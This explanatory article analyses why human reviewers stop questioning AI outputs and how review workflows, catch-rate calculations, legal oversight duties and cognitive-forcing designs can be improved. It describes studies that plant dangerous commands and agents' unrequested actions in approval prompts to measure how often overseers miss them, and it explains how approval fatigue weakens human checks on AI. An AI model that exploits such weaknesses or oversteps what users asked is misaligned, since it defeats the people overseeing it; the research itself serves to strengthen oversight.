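# Designing review workflows that prompt human reviewers to challenge AI decisions

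## Why people who review AI decisions stop questioning them

Organisations that let AI recommend or carry out decisions often have a person check its work. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious spots, a programmer approves each command before a coding agent runs it, and a caseworker confirms or refuses a model's recommendation on an application. These checks add safety only if the person notices when the AI is wrong. Studies in aviation, medicine and software have repeatedly found that people who check a mostly reliable machine miss many of its errors.

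The reviewer is the person who checks an AI output and can change it, before or after it takes effect. A challenge is any act that questions the output, such as asking for evidence, sending it back, or escalating it to someone else. An override is a challenge that replaces the AI's decision with the reviewer's own. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the trust people feel. For example, a caseworker may distrust a system and still approve its output without question to save time.

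Suppose an office receives 1,000 yes-or-no AI recommendations a week, for instance on whether to approve applications, and 40 of them are wrong, an error rate of 4%. Each recommendation has one of four outcomes. The table shows how many have each outcome when the team of reviewers challenges 50 recommendations in the week.

| | AI recommendation right (960) | AI recommendation wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
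| Reviewer accepts | Right output accepted: 930 | Wrong output accepted: 20 |
| Reviewer challenges | Right output challenged: 30 | Wrong output challenged: 20 |

The team's challenge rate is 5%. Its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that it challenges, is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Its false-challenge rate, the share of right outputs that it challenges, is 30 out of 960, or about 3%. The office could learn little from the challenge rate alone, because a reviewer who challenged 50 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would have the same challenge rate but catch, on average, only two of the 40 errors. A challenge to a right output is not always underreliance. If the reviewer asks for evidence, reads it and then accepts the output, the challenge has only taken a few minutes.

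People sometimes accept wrong advice from AI and sometimes reject right advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Rejecting right advice was the more common mistake. But respondents had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which most reviewers of AI outputs have not.

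### One dangerous command among routine ones

The office does not know which 40 recommendations are wrong, so it cannot calculate its catch rate from its records. Researchers get around this problem by planting known errors. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes one such experiment, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer and, in manual mode, asks the user to approve or refuse its commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful.

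Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At the testers' overall rate, the office's reviewers would stop about five of the week's 40 wrong recommendations, and at the late-session rate they would stop about two.

Readers should treat these figures with some care. Anthropic published them to support a change to its own product, replacing most of the prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have cared less than a programmer would, because they were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points rather than following anyone through a session. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also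 have been the ones who click quickly. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so half of the table above cannot be filled in.

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. It interprets this difference as a sign that people approve permission prompts by reflex and examine plans more carefully. That is plausible, but the difference could have other causes. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, and people may reject plans more often because plans more often miss what they wanted. The experiment with the dangerous command is much stronger evidence.

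Other studies report higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Although they read plain-language descriptions, saw only 18 prompts, and met an unwanted action more than a third of the time, 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, while only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients did worse, catching about a quarter to a third of planted errors in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify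 Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

So there is no single human catch rate. Four causes help to explain why it is often low, and they respond to different things.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking information and using one's own judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong output, for example when a caseworker confirms a refusal that the file does not support. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

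*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated it. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, giving the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

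The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how much they would do so in routine clinical work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce. The experiment also compared mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided.

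In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from Britain's National Health Service interpret the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cases where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, an increase in errors of omission. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on those images when they had the AI.

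The same readers coped better with false alarms. Where the AI marked something harmless, the share of cases they correctly left alone rose from 21% to 39%. The research team, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, suggests that readers may dismiss false marks, and wants vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers. A false mark gives readers a specific place to check, which they don't have when the AI marks nothing. That would fit with *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), where AI support improved cancer detection while radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient as long as the AI marks the right areas.

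False AI marks still mislead some reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of harmless brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers, but its experts were misled less than those in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

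Sánchez's review also reports that the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether experimenters attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so some apparent automation bias may be the ordinary way people take advice. Reviewers can also rely too heavily on an AI when it is wrong and still do better with it overall. In a Swedish screening trial of some 106,000 women, also covered in the review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists.

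### Anchoring on the answer shown first

Anchoring is the influence that the first piece of information has on a later judgement, whether or not it deserves any weight. In a review, the reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first. Some researchers count anchoring as part of automation bias, but the difference matters in practice because a reviewer with automation bias stops looking, while an anchored reviewer may look carefully and still end up too close to the AI's answer.

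Researchers who study advice measure the pull with the weight of advice:

*weight* = (*final estimate* − *first estimate*) / (*advice* − *first estimate*)

If a pathologist thinks that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it outright. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice; general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved 54% of the way.

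Rosbach and colleagues ran this task with 28 pathology experts, who estimated tumour cell percentages in 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving half the weight to good, independent advice is sensible, and the experts' estimates improved overall. The harm came when wrong AI estimates led experts to replace right first estimates with wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%. Studies in other medical fields have found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates look small beside the mammography results of Dratsch and colleagues, but they count only judgements that changed from right to wrong, while the mammography results also include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

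The office's caseworkers can only answer yes or no, but anchoring can still affect the steps that lead to their answer. A caseworker who starts from "approve" may accept an ambiguous payslip that one who starts from "refuse" might reject.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of airport baggage screening in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

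Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so poor images cannot explain those misses. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and laboratory differed in more than the proportion of cancers, but argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed they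 were reading real patients' scans.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible mechanisms that researchers associate with these misses: people stop searching sooner, they need stronger evidence before they call something a target, and features of the target draw their eyes less. The effect has persisted even when experimenters imposed a delay before the response or showed searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

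Adding reviewers does not reliably help either, because when targets are rare, all reviewers tend to miss them more often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed students' judgements on whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images did, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes missed more. If three independent reviewers each detect a target with probability *p*, at least two of them detect it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. When cancerous cells were less rare, the students detected more than half of them, and voting reduced their misses.

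All this evidence comes from people searching images for a visible target, such as a tumour. A wrong AI recommendation about a payslip is a different sort of target, so applying the evidence to it is an inference. Even with images, the effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was easy. Research on automation itself offers some support, however. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same is true in offices, reviewers would be less likely to catch each error from a model that made 5 a week than from one that made 40. The finding also complicates the objection that Dratsch and colleagues used too many wrong suggestions, because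 radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion in nearly one case out of three had more reason to be wary than they would have in a clinic.

### Habituation over a long queue

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It depends on how many similar items the reviewer has already reviewed, whereas the prevalence effect depends on how rare the errors are. The fall from 17% to 5% in the Claude Code experiment looks like habituation, though tiredness or a wish to finish would cause the same decline.

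In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission prompts for AI tools, only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and computer files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Someone who finds that reading prompts doesn't help has a good reason, besides boredom, to stop. Checking also takes effort, and when most outputs are right, accepting them without checking can be reasonable.

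A record of steady approval is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

Showing reviewers fewer prompts may not make them more careful with the ones that remain. In Yan's experiment, one group judged every action, while a second group of 35 participants first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. The second group saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the first. But they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions that came up for approval, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Perhaps people who had already written a rule felt that they had dealt with the risk. However, the two groups are not strictly comparable, because the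 rules determined which actions came up and Yan assigned some of the later recruits to the second group without randomising.

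## Setting the goal of a review: accuracy and legal duties

An organisation has to decide what its reviews are for before it can improve them. The office with 1,000 recommendations a week might want fewer wrong decisions, a fair hearing for applicants, or a record that would satisfy a regulator. These goals require different designs, and a review can meet one but not another.

### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

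*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to define success. Under the first, the person and the AI together should be more accurate than the AI alone, which would show that the reviewer was worth adding. Under the second, they should be no less accurate than the person alone, which would show that adding the AI did no harm.

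The office's example shows how the two standards can conflict. Without review, the AI makes 40 errors in 1,000. If the reviewers turned all 50 of their challenges into overrides, they would correct 20 errors and introduce 30 new ones, leaving 50. Suppose the same caseworkers would make 100 errors without the AI. Review would then leave half as many errors as the caseworkers would make alone, but the office would make even fewer by using the AI without review. Now suppose a faulty update raises the AI's errors to 300 and review brings them down to 150. The reviewed decisions would contain half as many errors as the AI's, but the office would make fewer errors if it switched the AI off.

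Schlicker and colleagues saw both patterns in one experiment, in which physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians using it were right 81% of the time. As the AI got worse, the physicians using it did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians.

To meet both standards, a team has to do better than the AI and at least as well as the unaided person, and an organisation often does not know which is harder. Reviewers who defer to the AI will do well while it works and badly when it malfunctions, and reviewers who trust themselves have the opposite problem. For a stable model tested on the organisation's own cases, beating the AI seems the natural standard. For a new model, or one whose inputs are changing, it may matter more that people do no worse with the AI than they would alone. Schlicker and colleagues also argue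 that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system's outputs in bulk, may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a physician under time pressure. If so, organisations should not rely on the people who check individual cases to notice a gradual decline.

The best-known summary of older experiments is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

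Those experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the average is weak evidence about any current product. The pattern has partly held up. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment also lowered a good AI's accuracy, but they did not benefit from the AI when they were more accurate than it, perhaps because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, which fits the finding that AI helps people do better than they would alone. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it.

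### How accurate overrides must be

Whether reviewers beat the AI depends on three numbers, at least for decisions with only two possible answers. Let *p* be the AI error rate, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false-challenge rate, and assume for now that every challenge ends in an override. Out of *N* outputs, *pN* are wrong. Reviewers override a share *h* of these, and because there are only two answers, each of these overrides corrects an error. They also override a share *f* of the (1 − *p*)*N* right outputs, and each of those overrides creates an error. The number of errors after review is therefore:

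*errors* = *N* × [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

This is smaller than *pN* only if *p*·*h* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*f*, or, put another way, if

*h* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

At the office's error rate of 4%, the right-hand side is 0.96 / 0.04, or 24, so reviewers must be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The office's reviewers had a catch rate of 50% and a false-challenge rate of about 3.1%, a ratio of 16, so they added errors. The table shows how the required ratio rises as the AI improves.

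| AI error rate | Ratio *h*/*f* must exceed | With a 75% catch rate, *f* must stay below | With a 50% catch rate, *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 4% | 24 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The same reviewers can therefore help in one queue and do harm in another. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action of an AI assistant were about 10 times as likely to block an unrequested action as a required one. At that ratio, reviewers prevent more mistakes than they make if more than about 9% of actions are unwanted, and in the experiment 39% were. At the office's rate of 4%, reviewers who performed the same way would make more mistakes than they prevented, and the prevalence effect might make them perform even worse.

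The condition gives all errors equal weight, but some errors often do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one, the required ratio falls to (1 − *p*) / (*k*·*p*). A programmer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute, while one who approves a destructive command may lose a week's work. If the second mistake is ten times as harmful, the required ratio at a 4% error rate is 2.4 rather than 24. For the office, refusing an eligible family may do far more harm than approving an ineligible one, so the office should calculate *h* and *f* separately for recommendations to refuse and recommendations to approve.

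Decisions with more than two possible answers are harder to improve, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. A radiologist who rightly rejects the suggested grade for a mammogram still has to choose the right grade from the rest. If only a share *r* of overrides of wrong outputs lead to the right answer, the term *p*·*h* in the condition becomes *p*·*h*·*r*.

A challenge need not end in an override. Suppose the office's reviewers must check the original documents before overriding anything. After checking, they drop 25 of their 30 mistaken challenges and keep 18 of their 20 correct ones. The office then has 20 errors that nobody challenged, 2 that reviewers challenged but let through, and 5 that they introduced. That makes 27 errors, compared with 40 without review. The reviewers challenged the same outputs as before, but checking the documents made review reduce errors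 instead of adding them. An office that tells reviewers to be more sceptical without giving them a way to check their suspicions may well get the 50 errors instead.

### Choosing which cases to review

Another way to meet the condition is to send reviewers a queue with a higher error rate. Many models produce a confidence score with each answer. Suppose the office sends its reviewers the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence, and these contain 30 of the week's 40 errors. The error rate in the review queue is then 15%, and the required ratio falls from 24 to less than 6. If the catch and false-challenge rates stay the same and every challenge again ends in an override, the reviewers would correct 15 errors and introduce about 5. About 30 errors would remain at the end of the week, compared with 50 when the same reviewers checked everything.

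This works only if low-confidence cases are more likely to contain errors. The office can check by having someone work through a few hundred past cases from scratch and count how many of the errors fall in the low-confidence group. Even with a useful score, some errors will be in high-confidence cases (10 in this example), and the selected queue gives the office no information about them. The office should therefore also review a random sample of the other 800 cases. A sample of 40 a week would contain at least one of those errors in only about four weeks out of ten, so it would do little to reduce them. But if a fault raised the error rate among those cases to 20%, the sample would contain about eight errors, and the office would have a good chance of noticing.

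The form of oversight should depend on risk as well as confidence. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) want a person involved in the decisions for high- and medium-risk uses, such as screening patients for a clinical trial. For low-risk uses, they would let the AI work independently while a person monitors it and handles the cases it flags. Their example is processing reports of non-serious side effects, where the AI passes on any report whose seriousness or cause is in doubt. They concede that review causes delay, which can be dangerous in an emergency.

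A framework of this kind identifies where errors would do the most harm, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch them. Reviewers may judge some high-stakes decisions no better than the AI does. In those cases, the organisation needs a better check, such as a second source of evidence, more than it needs another person's approval.

Reversibility mostly affects when the review should happen. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes oversight as most consequential while a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That timing matters a great deal for a payment to a stranger or the deletion of a file. If the office can easily reverse a decision, for instance by reinstating an application that the AI misclassified, it can check a sample afterwards and keep its reviewers' time for decisions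 it cannot undo.

Time is usually what runs out first. A reviewer's daily capacity is:

*cases per day* = *minutes available* / (*minutes per case* + *challenge rate* × *extra minutes per challenge*)

Suppose each caseworker has six hours a day for reviews, reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, and a challenge takes another 30 minutes. In the low-confidence queue, caseworkers challenge about 10% of cases, so the average case takes 15 minutes and each caseworker can handle 24 a day. Two caseworkers can handle 240 in a five-day week, just enough for the 200 selected cases and the random sample of 40.

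If the same two people had to review all 1,000 recommendations, they would have 3.6 minutes for each, including time for challenges. Reviewing all of them at the proper pace would take seven or eight people. An organisation that skips this calculation may, without realising it, give its reviewers only enough time to skim. The 12-minute figure should come from timing careful reviewers on real files, because the average time in the existing logs may only reflect how fast people click.

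### Reasons for review that are not about accuracy

A review may be worth having even if it does not reduce errors. A refused applicant may want to explain a gap in their income, correct a mistake in the file, or hear reasons from someone who can change the result. An AI that is right 96% of the time does not provide these opportunities through its accuracy. The applicant may also have information that the model lacked, so the AI's output could be reasonable given the file and the decision still wrong.

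The European Union's TechDispatch includes fairness in its definition of effective oversight, alongside preventing harm and improving the quality and accountability of decisions. But human review can also help an organisation avoid accountability. The same document cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person absorbs the blame for the system's failures. A caseworker with 3.6 minutes per file is in roughly that position. Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. He proposes that institutions justify and oversee the use of an algorithm instead of relying mainly on individual reviewers.

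Schlicker and colleagues note that handing tasks to AI may erode physicians' skills, and that requiring physicians to make their own assessments may help preserve those skills, though it takes longer. A hospital might accept the extra time so that its staff can still do the work when the system fails.

### European and British law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The stated aim, which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. Article 26 requires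 the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act as adopted would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies must now comply. She complains that nobody explains how to comply or how to enforce the duty. She overstates the enforcement problem, because the Act provides for fines. But the Act sets no minimum for review time or for the share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, so organisations must work out for themselves what effective oversight requires.

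Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

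A decision with only token human review still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

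These rules limit what the office can do with its selected queue. If it reviews 240 cases and lets the AI decide the other 760, it is making 760 solely automated decisions, and the effects are probably significant for the applicants it refuses. The office could avoid automated refusals by having a person review every recommendation to refuse and using confidence scores only to select among the approvals. That would reduce the gain in accuracy, and the office would need more than two reviewers if the AI recommended many refusals.

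The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act permits most such decisions as long as the people affected receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. An organisation with a high rate of agreement therefore needs other evidence that its reviewers assessed the outputs, although the rate alone does not prove that they failed to do so.

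### Colorado's demand for evidence

Colorado has gone further in specifying that evidence. The governor signed the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits when an automated output "materially influences" them.

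The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

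- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the subject knowledge to conduct that review.

The rules include an example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, unlike one who simply hires the top name on the list. Staney points out that the presumption only settles whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated.

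The Colorado Department of Law's earlier *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from August, set out two alternative tests. In the first, possible rebuttal evidence included a record that the decision-maker had reached an independent judgment before the AI's output was available. The second relied on someone with authority and expertise independently analyzing other information. The adopted list that Staney quotes is closer to the second test, but it also requires sufficient time. A judgment recorded in advance would presumably still help an employer show independence.

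If the law covers the tool, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the explanation to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewers. If a decision went against someone because their file was incomplete, the organisation had to tell them what was missing, but it did not have to accept the new information until they asked for human review.

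Applicants have a right to that review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. According to Staney, under the adopted rules the organisation must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". These reviews need their own staff. If the office refused 300 people a week, one in ten asked for a review and each review took 45 minutes, the reviews would take 22.5 hours a week, or three-quarters of one caseworker's reviewing time.

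It is uncertain how soon any of this will matter in practice. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, organisations have 60 days to correct a violation, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Businesses also object to the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. He also argued that the state's stated intention to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind it later.

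California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but treat the reviewer differently. They apply only where a system makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A system with such a reviewer therefore falls outside California's rules. In Colorado, a system falls within the rules if the reviewer has seen the AI's score, unless the organisation can show that the review was independent.

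All these legal tests concern the conditions of a review, such as time, information and authority, and none requires reviewers to catch a certain share of the AI's errors. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's errors misled physicians even though they could replay each recording without limit and reject the AI's answer. One item on Colorado's list could even make reviews worse. Staney reports that an employer may also cite as evidence a decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output. A manager who wants such evidence on file has a reason to want some overrides every month, whether or not the AI was wrong. If the AI is accurate, most overrides made for that purpose would be mistakes. Notes on which documents the reviewer read and what they found would support the employer's case without creating that incentive.

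## Asking for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's answer

Colorado's August draft would have let an employer cite a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before the AI's output was available. Researchers have studied the same procedure for a different purpose, to help people notice more of an AI's errors. Asking for the reviewer's judgement first is the best-known form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to the interface that makes the reviewer think before accepting an output.

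The idea comes from medicine, where doctors used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements long before they had AI advice. Results there were mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had learned about common thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases in one trial, but in another study, training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Both studies tested training, which people have to remember to apply, whereas AI researchers build the step into the software.

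### Forms of cognitive forcing

With a **required first judgement**, the software hides the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has read the file and chosen "approve" or "refuse". The software then locks that answer and shows the recommendation, and the caseworker makes a final decision, which can differ from the first. Because the caseworker starts from their own reading, anchoring should pull them towards that reading and away from the AI's answer.

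The caseworker may then become attached to the first answer and favour evidence that supports it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends a different remedy for each bias. Considering several possible answers at the start may be enough to reduce anchoring, but someone who already favours an answer may have to search deliberately for evidence against it.

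A **delay** hides the AI's answer for a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, while the reviewer looks at the file. It weakens anchoring only if the reviewer uses the time to form an opinion, and the record will not show whether they did.

With an **answer on request**, the reviewer sees the file and a button that reveals the AI's recommendation. People sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, and may read advice more attentively when they have asked for it. The recommendation cannot anchor a reviewer who decides before clicking, but a reviewer who clicks immediately sees it before forming a judgement, as in the ordinary interface.

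A **partial answer** leaves out the recommendation but gives some of the information behind it. For example, the software might show that a payslip lists less income than the application form, without recommending whether to refuse. The reviewer has no verdict to anchor on, though the choice of facts can still steer them. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that such information explains only the machine's decision and doesn't help the reviewer assess the other options. A milder version shows the AI's answer with only part of its explanation. Because the reviewer sees the answer, any protection against anchoring has to come from the effort of working out the rest of the explanation.

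All four forms make it harder to save effort by accepting the AI's answer without thinking, which is roughly how *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets them.

### The experiment that introduced the idea to AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They showed photographs of meals to 260 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 participants. Most of those they excluded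 had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. A comparison group had no AI. Each participant tried two of these designs. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
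|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Total accuracy barely changed, which implies that cognitive forcing made people slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from these averages gives them an accuracy of about 67% when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's answer immediately.

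That loss matters more when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the same changes occurred in the office with 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 40 are wrong. Caseworkers would make about 8 more right decisions on the 40 files where the AI was wrong (a gain of 19 percentage points), but about 48 fewer on the other 960 (a loss of 5 points). The 5-point figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

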